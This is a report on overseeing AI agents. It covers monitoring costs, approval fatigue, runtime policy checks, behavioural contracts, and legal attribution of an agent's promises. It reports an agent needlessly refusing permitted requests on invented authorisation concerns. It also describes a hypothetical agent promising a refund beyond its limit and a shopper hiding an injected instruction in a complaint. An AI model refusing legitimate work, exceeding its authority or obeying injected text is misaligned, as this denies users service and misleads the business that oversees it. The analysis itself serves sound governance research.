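> 10 × 90% = 9 real alerts
>
> 9,990 × 1% ≈ 100 false alarms
>
> 9 + 100 = 109 alerts
>
> 109 × 5 minutes = 545 minutes, or about 9 hours

Normal actions outnumber out-of-bounds ones by about a thousand to one, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 11 false alarms for every real alert. Monitoring still misses one out-of-bounds action a day.

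Nine hours is more than one person's shift, and covering alerts that can arrive at any time takes even more staff. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. A retailer that can't afford this could let the agent pay refunds only during working hours.

Anthropic has published error rates for the software that approves Claude Code's actions. It works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower, more careful check then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Applied to the large retailer's 10,000 daily actions, with five minutes of a person's time for every alert, the rates would give these results:

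| Monitoring software | Real alerts | False alarms | Review time per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 9 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 1.6 hours |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (catches 93.4%, wrongly flags 8.5%) | 9 | 849 | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's two stages together (catch 83%, wrongly flag 0.4%) | 8 | 40 | 4 hours |

Anthropic's second stage would save about 68 hours of work a day and miss roughly one more bad action. Most retailers would accept that trade for an agent handling $200 refunds, but probably not for one that could delete the customer database.

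The comparison is rough because Anthropic's software evaluates coding, not refunds. Its miss rate was also measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Claude Code avoids most of the staffing problem by returning a blocked action to the agent, which then looks for a safer way to do the job. It escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if nobody is available. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of taking five minutes of someone's time.

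### How people respond to approval requests

The staffing calculation assumes that people will recognise a real alert when they receive one. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, then reported 97% in August 2026.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people pay attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only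 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The overlap between the two sets of results especially weakens the case for human review. People refused only six dangerous commands that the software allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a very small gain for so many interruptions.

The results warrant some caution because the testers worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. An engineer protecting a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to explain why it was making its automated mode the default. But the gap is so large that neither point is likely to account for all of it.

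Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker but supports the same conclusion. The company studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in automated mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their projects may explain part of the gap.

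Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If an approval step annoys people enough, they may bypass it, and it then provides no protection.

Anthropic's February study is more favourable to experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

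Most user interruptions of AI agents seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude infer the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, rather than asking users. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was stopping a harmful action. This suggests that users pay attention to whether the work is going well, which isn't quite the same as noticing a threat.

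The same study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The retailer should welcome these questions but can't depend on them, because an agent that has misread an order may be confident in its reading and not ask.

### Asking less often

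One objection to human oversight is that approval becomes routine. If people click "approve" 97 times out of 100, the retailer pays for their time and gets little protection. The retailer may even be worse off, because a supplier's indemnity may not cover actions that a person approved.

Supporters reply that the problem is the number and quality of the requests. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single step, but 39% of the agent's plans for a whole job. People evidently do read requests when there is something worth deciding. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan, since many of the rejections may have been about style or approach.

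Agents could make far fewer requests if they asked people only about irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day would make 80 requests, or less than seven hours' work at five minutes each. However, almost half of the sample came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. A refund agent spends much of its time sending money and messages, so a larger share of its actions would be irreversible.

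The retailer can also improve the requests. One request covering eight similar refunds is more useful than eight separate ones, because the reviewer can see the pattern. For complex cases, IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, it suggests asking them to write down their reasons. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, reduced the load on its engineers by letting them run coding agents in isolated environments, where the agents need permission less often.

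Companies can also measure whether reviewers are paying attention. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These figures can be misleading, because a careful reviewer with an excellent agent will also approve nearly everything. The retailer could run a better test by copying Anthropic's experiment. Each month it would add ten obviously bad refund requests to the queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many its staff reject. If they reject only two, the approval step needs redesigning.

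*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes reducing oversight gradually, starting with people in charge of decisions and giving the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. The paper illustrates this with an agent that drafts emails to customers and waits for approval, without testing the proposal. GovTech has taken a similar approach. In October 2025 it gave coding agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without outside tools, and it has since begun to extend access to other agencies.

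This is sensible, but reviewers get used to approving everything during the months when an agent makes few mistakes. A record of 2,000 approvals is therefore good evidence of reliability only if the reviewers would have noticed a bad request among them.

### What Singapore's framework recommends

Singapore launched IMDA's framework on January 22, 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations, so it doesn't create legal duties as a statute would. IMDA published the current version on May 20 and updated it on June 5.

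IMDA asks organisations to decide which actions need a person's approval, train the people who give it, and check regularly that their oversight still works. These checkpoints should cover high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users may also set their own limits. Automated monitoring should support the reviewers, and organisations should define a level of intervention for each type of alert. The May version added advice on tracking override rates and response times.

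The retailer's $200 threshold seems consistent with IMDA's framework, provided that someone monitors the smaller refunds. IMDA lists "making payments" among its examples of irreversible actions, and a strict reading would require a person to approve every $80 refund. But IMDA also describes agents that ask for approval only before a payment above a set amount, and it accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale.

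### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These categories probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that handles refunds.

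The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text of the rule on design. The provider, which is roughly the supplier in this case, must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
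- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule doesn't apply to some police, border and asylum work.

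Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations using the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). A junior employee who can see a bad decision but cannot reverse it would not meet this standard. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that deployers must monitor the system and, if a risk appears, suspend it and inform those concerned. A company with an escalation procedure would already have much of this in place.

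None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act a few days earlier, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need in order to comply were late. *Article 26*, an online edition of that part of the act, gives the new dates:

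| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The duty on automation bias may be the weakest part of Article 14, because it concerns awareness rather than results. A recruitment company could warn its staff about over-relying on the agent and still have reviewers who approve nearly every rejection the agent proposes. IMDA's advice to audit the reviewers has less legal force but would be more likely to expose the problem. The company has until December 2027 to test its reviewers by planting mistakes and counting how many they catch.

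## Whether acceptable limits can be written in advance

Even with live monitoring, someone has to decide beforehand that eight refunds just under $200 in an hour are too many. Contract clauses and policy checks depend even more on such decisions, and a customer that bears its own losses has to make them with little help. Yet companies buy agents partly because they can't foresee every step of the work. If the retailer could foresee every step, ordinary refund software would be cheaper and more predictable.

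Suppose a manufacturer recalls an $80 kettle as a fire hazard, and 300 shoppers ask for refunds on the same morning. If the refund agent has paid nothing else that day, it pays the first 62, which come to $4,960, and its software holds the other 238 for a person to review. The daily limit has worked as written, but the retailer would rather have paid everyone at once. Nobody thought of recalls when setting the limit, and a rule that only adds up refunds treats a recall the same way as fraud.

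### Why contracts have gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in agreements between people. In theory, an employer could write a *complete contingent contract*, which fixes what the worker receives for every action in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why this is usually impossible. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

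Most of their reasons carry over to the refund agent:

| Why a contract has a gap | Example for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody thought of the case | A safety recall |
| Covering the case would cost too much | A separate limit for each of 40,000 products |
| A court couldn't verify the facts | A rule to refund only honest shoppers |
| The parties expect to know more later | Limits for the first holiday season |
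| One party gains from silence | A supplier that knows of a weakness and doesn't mention it |

Careful drafting can close some of these gaps, but it can't enable a court to observe whether a shopper was honest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were mainly concerned with *reward functions*, the scores that developers use to train some AI systems, so their paper doesn't show how often a commercial contract for an agent will fail. It does give a good reason not to treat every gap as a drafting error.

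### What fills the gaps for an agent

Contracts between people work despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because custom and the courts add an unwritten term. A worker who smashed the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

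"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that AI systems will need some way to consult norms from outside their instructions. A fixed list of values wouldn't be enough, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. For example, a worker carrying boxes would normally avoid breaking a vase in the way, but should probably break it if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

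Courts can still fill gaps in the contract between the retailer and its supplier, but only long after the money has gone. When the refund agent chooses its next step, it can rely only on its instructions, what the model learned in training and any person it can ask. Language models have improved greatly since 2018, and a current one has learned a lot about custom from its training text. It would probably avoid breaking the vase, and it might recognise a recall if a shopper mentioned one.

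But the worker in the example also has something to lose. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a language-model agent typically exists for a single task, so punishing it makes no sense. The paper proposes stopping an agent automatically when it breaks a limit, such as a budget. That is sensible, but someone still has to write the limit first, which is the original problem.

Economists also suggest settling who decides when the contract doesn't cover a situation. In the research that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, the parties do best jointly when this authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the result. In a recall, that is probably the retailer, which knows the product and will have to deal with the shoppers. This supports giving the customer the right to change limits and suspend the agent, even if the supplier wrote most of the contract.

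### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A retailer can foresee a danger and still be unable to express it as a rule about one tool call. The refund agent needs to read the customer database and send emails, and each action is usually harmless. But if the agent reads a list of home addresses and then emails it to a stranger, the two actions together are a data breach. Ordinary permissions can't prevent this, because the agent needs permission for both actions.

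Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose judging each action by the execution path that led to it. Their policies are functions with four inputs:

| Input | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's identity (*A*) | Its registered purpose, owner, version and risk class | The refund agent, version 3 |
| The path so far (*P*) | The steps it has completed on this task | It has read a list of home addresses |
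| The proposed action (*s*) | The next step and its values, before it happens | Email this text to an outside address |
| The state of the organisation (Σ) | Facts that all agents and tasks share | Unapproved refunds in the last 24 hours total $4,900 |

The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy:

> π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision later.

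One of their example policies deals with leaks. Suppose the retailer rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10. The policy scores each message to an outsider by taking the highest rating of any data the agent has read so far and dividing it by 10. An email sent before the agent has read anything sensitive scores 0. The same email scores 8/10, or 0.8, if the agent's path to sending it included reading home addresses rated 8.

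The software then combines the scores from all policies. If the leak policy gives 0.8 and another policy gives 0.1, the combined score is

> 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.82

The software lets the action through, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person) or blocks it and ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation chooses. The aim is to get as much useful work done as possible across all agents while keeping expected violations within a set limit. The aim has to include useful work because blocking everything would otherwise be the best policy.

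Kaptein and colleagues treat ordinary access control as a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. They don't count an instruction in the prompt as a policy.

The leak policy would work badly for the refund agent, which almost always reads a shopper's address and then emails that shopper. A better rule would compare the recipient with the person whose record the agent has read. The framework can express this rule because the proposed action includes the recipient, but someone still has to think of it. Path-based rules therefore mainly help a company write down dangers it already understands.

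Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment and describe their contribution as conceptual. They do describe an early product from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. Its scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has calibrated them against real violations, so a score of 0.8 doesn't yet mean an 80% chance of a breach. To calibrate them, the company would need many records of agents' work in which people had marked the actual violations.

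### Fifty refunds of $190

The refund agent shows why the fourth input matters. Without a daily total, the agent could pay 50 refunds of $190 on 50 different orders, or $9,500 in all, without breaking any rule about a single order. Checking the path wouldn't help either, because each complaint is a separate task whose path contains one ordinary refund. RATION's running totals would miss the pattern for the same reason.

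The $5,000 limit in the drafted refund clause works because it applies to all the agent's tasks combined. The agent could pay 26 of these refunds, totaling $4,940, and the software would hold the 27th. If staff then rejected the rest, the retailer would save $4,560.

The shared total also has to be up to date. Kyvvu's product lets its shared records lag slightly when many agents work at once, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that it may miss some violations as a result. If the total is $4,900 and the software checks two $90 refunds at the same time, each check might calculate a new total of $4,990 and allow the payment, which would bring the real total to $5,080. An $80 overrun hardly matters, but a retailer with hundreds of simultaneous tasks could exceed the limit by much more, so its software should update the total before it checks the next refund.

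The best argument for writing limits in advance is that the retailer doesn't need to predict who will send 50 claims, or why. The same cap limits the loss from a fraud, a software fault or a badly worded instruction. In the kettle recall, however, the cap also holds back payments that the retailer wants to make.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Another approach is to assume that an agent will sometimes stray and try to limit how far. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes contracts that software checks while an agent works. These are programming contracts, not legally enforceable agreements. Each sets conditions for starting the task, rules for the agent's state and actions, and steps for recovering from a violation.

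The rules are either hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule, such as a ban on refunds above $1,000, breaches the contract. The agent may break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers within a set number of steps. To satisfy the contract, the agent must meet a chosen minimum probability both of finishing a session without a hard violation and of recovering from soft violations in time.

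As with a 99% accuracy target, setting that probability at 99% would still allow a hard violation in about 20 of the retailer's 2,000 monthly complaints.

The best-known result in the paper concerns *drift*, the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from what the contract describes. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with a measure of how far its recent mix of actions differs from a reference period. Bhardwaj assumes that drift changes like this:

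> change in drift = α − γ × current drift + random noise

Here α is the agent's natural drift rate and γ is the rate at which enforcement corrects drift. If α is 0.05 per turn and γ is 0.25, drift tends to rise until it reaches 0.2. At that point the correction is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which cancels the natural drift. In general, the long-run average is α/γ.

The proof holds for any system that follows this equation, but it doesn't show that agents follow it. It assumes that both rates stay constant and that the correction grows in proportion to the drift. A prompt injection or a new model version could suddenly change the drift rate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, describes these contracts as an initial step and notes that a quantitative theorem about their robustness is still missing.

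The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. According to the theorem, average drift stays below 1 if γ is greater than α, but the score can't exceed 1 anyway. The average can also stay low when a single payment breaks a rule. Bhardwaj's test contract had 12 rules, so if they have equal weight, breaking one adds only 0.05 to the score under the default settings (0.6 × 1/12). A $1,200 refund would count separately as a hard violation, but the limit on drift wouldn't prevent it.

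Bhardwaj tested the idea on four models giving financial advice in 12-turn sessions. No model's average drift score rose above 0.264. GPT-5.2's average stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth, so the test doesn't show where it would have settled. In a separate test with shorter sessions, removing the recovery steps left every model's average drift unchanged, although the theory predicts an increase. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) restate the theorem in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* and acknowledge that they have not tested the drift equation.

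In six-turn sessions, the contracts enabled the software to find five to seven soft violations that nobody would otherwise have counted. But Bhardwaj warns that "unspecified behaviors are unmonitored", and that a contract with a few shallow rules could produce high scores and false confidence. The method therefore measures how well an agent keeps to written limits, not whether those limits are the right ones.

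A second agent assigned to catch what the rules leave out is likely to give a retailer much less protection than it would if the two agents failed independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. When the models came from different vendors, both failed on 79% of such tasks. The study used mid-sized open models, and the second agent may have inherited some of its errors from the first.

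### The cost of tight limits

A company can make its limits stricter to guard against gaps, but the agent may then refuse work it should do. Greenwood tested this for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative by giving an agent a written contract and a file of the user's authorisations, including spending limits and approved sellers. A language model judged the agent's final responses, and the agent passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios.

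The agent did well on the clearest duties. In every scenario, it met a legal requirement to give the user a chance to prevent or correct a mistake. Some of its failures came from too much caution, when it declined requests within its authority and cited concerns about authorisation that had no basis in the scenario. Greenwood describes this as a tension between the duty to act and the duty to stay within scope.

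The test used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may well do better. With only 40 consumer scenarios, that model's true pass rate could plausibly be from 68% to 91%. Greenwood's team chose the scenarios by hand and hasn't measured how much the judge's verdicts vary. The result is decent evidence that a written contract can lead to needless refusals, but it doesn't reliably show how often that happens today.

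Limits in software can also block too much, as Progent did on open-ended tasks. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many mild concerns can add up to a block. If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A company that pauses every action scoring above 0.3 would stop this one, although its score under each individual policy was well below that limit. The formula also assumes the policies are independent. If all ten depend on the same fact, the real risk may be closer to 5% than 40%.

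Payment terms can make the problem worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on repair shops that pay mechanics for each completed repair, which tempts the mechanics to recommend unnecessary repairs. A supplier that must pay for every refund above the limit, but loses nothing when the agent turns away an honest shopper, has a similar reason to make the agent refuse claims. The retailer should therefore also set a target for wrongly refused claims.

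Stricter limits also take more staff time. Suppose the retailer cuts the $200 limit to $50, and 1,200 of its monthly refunds are between those amounts. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 100 hours, or $2,000 at $20 an hour. If 1% of those refunds are bad and the reviewers catch half, they stop six bad payments worth at most $1,200. The retailer would lose money, and honest shoppers would wait longer. During a wave of fraud, when perhaps 10% of claims are bad, the same review could save up to $12,000.

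### The drafters' reply

Lawyers who favor written limits would give the agent a narrow purpose, revise its limits regularly and refer anything unlisted to a person. They don't claim to foresee every step. People already do much the same in contracts with each other. Some deliberately leave terms open and expect to renegotiate, and others rely on a third party with better information to complete the contract later.

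A contract can limit an agent to a narrow purpose without fixing its procedure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that describe a class of acceptable outcomes instead of a sequence of tool calls. For a cracked kettle, the outcomes might be a refund, a replacement or a referral to a person, and the agent may reach any of them in its own way. Under this method, limits that change more often than the rest of the contract go in a separate document with its own version number. After the recall, the retailer could raise the daily limit for that kettle for a week without changing anything else.

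Drafters can also write down what a limit depends on. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the agent must do from what its surroundings must provide. In its example, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming another service supplies valid information about that limit. If the service supplies the wrong figure, the agent hasn't broken its side of the contract. The drafter doesn't have to predict every way the information could be wrong.

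The reply is weakest on escalation. Under the drafted refund clause, an agent that can't tell which paragraph applies must pay nothing and refer the case. This covers every possible case in principle, but it works only if the agent or its software recognises that a case is unusual. Each of the fraudster's 25 claims fits the first paragraph perfectly, so nothing prompts a referral. A rule for unlisted cases is good at catching unfamiliar actions but often misses familiar ones taken in unfamiliar circumstances.

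Regular revision also has a drawback, because companies usually discover a gap through a loss. The retailer can accept this, since its first such loss is at most $5,000 a day. A company whose agent can delete the only copy of a database can't wait for a loss to reveal the gap, so it has to forbid the deletion or require approval from the start.

The drafters are largely right about the refund agent. The retailer can set limits on money, access and recipients without knowing what any shopper will write, even though it can't specify in advance which refunds are deserved. Their reply is much less convincing for an agent that handles supplier problems, because the company could cap the agent's spending but would struggle to list the acceptable outcomes.

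### Evidence that would settle the question

Existing tests can't show how well people foresee problems if the rule writers already know what the test contains, as AgentSpec's rule writers did. In a fairer test, one group would write the limits from a job description alone and leave them unchanged while the agent did several months of real work. A second group, without seeing the limits, would judge which actions were harmful. The researchers could then count the harmful actions the limits missed and the legitimate actions they blocked.

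They should repeat the test after each revision, using both a refund agent and one with a more open-ended job. If the drafters are right, each revision should reduce the misses without blocking more honest work. If new kinds of failure keep appearing at the same rate, or if only very strict limits prevent them, the case for monitoring becomes stronger.

The retailer could run a smaller version itself. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting new policies in a mode that records what they would have stopped but doesn't stop anything. The retailer could do this with its existing controls still in place, then compare the record with the refunds that staff later found to be wrong. This would take time, because rules that caught all of the first 30 bad refunds might still miss about 10% in the long run.

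## Who is bound when an agent does something unexpected

The retailer and its supplier agreed on the refund agent's limits, and shoppers don't know about them. Suppose a shopper tires of a $1,200 television after the return period has ended. The retailer owes nothing, but the software has no rule about what the agent can promise, and the agent writes, "Send it back and we'll refund the full $1,200." The shopper spends $60 on shipping. When the television arrives, the policy check blocks the refund because it exceeds the agent's $1,000 limit.

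The shopper's claim is against the retailer, so the supplier's contract doesn't determine whether the shopper can insist on the $1,200. An indemnity or warranty may let the retailer recover money from the supplier afterwards, up to any liability cap. If the television had never arrived, the retailer would owe the $1,200 under the sale itself, regardless of the agent's ceiling.

When an AI agent makes a promise, a court must decide whose promise it was before it can decide the promise's legal effect. *Attribution* is the legal rule that determines whose act an automated action counts as.

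### How the UN's model law assigns an agent's acts

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has the most direct rules on attribution. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers contracts that computer systems form or perform without a person reviewing each action, and it expressly includes systems whose output can vary. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person took part, so the retailer couldn't escape the promise just by showing that no employee had read it.

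Article 7 deals with attribution in four steps:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies between them.
2. Otherwise, the action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat attribution.
4. Other law decides what follows from it, such as who is liable.

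The first step doesn't help the retailer, because its agreement about the agent's limits is with the supplier, not the shopper. The UNCITRAL secretariat (2026) suggests a general clause on this point in a draft that would combine UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce. The clause would let parties vary some of the rules by agreement, but not in a way that affects the rights of anyone outside the agreement.

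The second step points to the retailer. UNCITRAL's official guide to the law (2025) lists factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. The retailer put the agent on its website, chose the limits and saves on wages. The supplier may run the system, but offering it as a service doesn't by itself make the supplier the user. The retailer doesn't need to have known about the message.

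Under the third step, other rules, such as the law of mistake, govern any complaint that the output was unexpected. The guide explains that attribution links an output to a person rather than to the system, and that liability is a separate matter. The $1,200 promise therefore counts as the retailer's, but contract law still determines whether the shopper can enforce it. The retailer also keeps any claim it has against its supplier.

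### When surprise is a defence

Under Article 8, a business can sometimes avoid being bound by an agent's unexpected action. The article is in square brackets, which means a country can enact the rest of the law without it. Some participants in the drafting thought a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with existing national law.

The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. Article 8 softens this. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions are both true:

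- the business could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the business did not expect it

Here is how the test might apply to three promises about the same television:

| The agent promises | Could the retailer reasonably have expected it? | Should the shopper have known it was a surprise? | Likely result under Article 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
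| $1,200, the price paid | Arguably | Probably not | The shopper can rely on it |
| $12,000, after misplacing a decimal point | Probably not | Yes | The shopper can't rely on it |
| $1,200, after the shopper hid an instruction in the complaint | Arguably | Yes | Uncertain |

The last result looks odd, since a fraudster shouldn't benefit from an attack just because such attacks are well known. The retailer would do better to rely on the ordinary law of fraud, which Article 8 leaves in place.

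The retailer's own limit could count against it under the first condition, because a rule against refunds above $1,000 suggests that somebody foresaw the agent exceeding that amount. The retailer could reply that it had good reason to expect its software to prevent this. That reply would be convincing for a payment that got past a well-tested check, but much weaker for a written promise, since nothing was checking the agent's messages.

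The second condition matters more to most shoppers. A refund equal to the purchase price looks normal, and the shopper can't see the $1,000 ceiling, so even a precisely drafted secret limit gives the retailer almost no help here.

### Which countries have adopted it

No country is on record so far as having adopted this model law. UNCITRAL's table of countries that have enacted its model laws has no column for it as of September 1, 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026). The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce has been far more influential, and UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by it.

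In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed the *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which recognises contracts that automated systems make without human review. It also lets people withdraw some typing errors. But it has no rule on attribution or on an agent's unexpected actions, so a court in Mauritius would have to look elsewhere for an answer about the television.

### The US act on electronic agents

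Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that can act without a person's review. Under section 14, these agents can form contracts with each other or with people, even if nobody on either side knew what the agents were doing. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat the actions of a person's electronic agents as the person's own. They regard the agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. An American court applying the Act could therefore reach the same starting point as Article 7.

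The act is less even-handed about errors. Section 10 protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper who wants one kettle types "11" instead of "1", and the agent charges for all 11 without offering a chance to correct the order. Even if the contract says otherwise, the shopper can cancel by promptly reporting the mistake and following reasonable instructions for returning the kettles, as long as the shopper hasn't used or benefited from them.

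The retailer has no matching right to undo its own agent's mistakes. Under the act, the parties' contract and general law, including the law of mistake, govern those. It is unclear whether section 10 would protect a shopper whose personal AI agent typed "11", because the section refers to an error made by the individual.

### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The best-known case on automated mistakes is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. In April 2017, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update part of its system and stopped receiving prices from outside markets. With few orders left on the exchange, its software wrongly calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade lacked enough collateral. It then bought the cryptocurrency ether on their behalf at the best price available.

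That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own program had a fallback for times when it lacked market data. It offered to sell at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04:

> 10 ÷ 0.04 = 250 times the market rate

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. B2C2 won, and a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the result. The exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible. Quoine pointed to a separate notice about reversing trades at abnormal prices, but the courts held that the notice wasn't part of the contract.

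Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. That argument depended partly on whether B2C2 had known of the mistake, and no person at B2C2 had been watching. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or had in mind when writing the program, and at anything learned before the trades. The programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect against missing data, not to exploit somebody's error. The majority also held that the mistake concerned how the exchange would work, not a term of the trades.

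One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 shouldn't profit just because its computer had made the trades. His reasoning is close to the "ought to have known" test in Article 8. Article 8 might therefore have produced a different result, but a court applying it would have to decide whether to imagine a person watching the trades when nobody was.

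*Quoine* is good evidence that a surprising result can bind the party it harms. It is a weaker guide to cases involving language models, because nobody programs how a model will respond to a particular complaint. If a shopper's agent negotiated a $12,000 refund with the retailer's agent overnight, a court could ask what the shopper intended when setting up the agent, but would probably find only an instruction such as "get me a good refund".

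### A chatbot's promise about a refund

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is closer to the television case. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of getting a ticket. It linked to the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

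Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

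The legal basis was *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. It wasn't breach of contract, and the difference could matter a lot to the shopper with the television:

| Claim | What the shopper would usually recover |
| --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | The promised $1,200, in return for the television |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The loss from relying on the message, here $60 for shipping, plus the television back |

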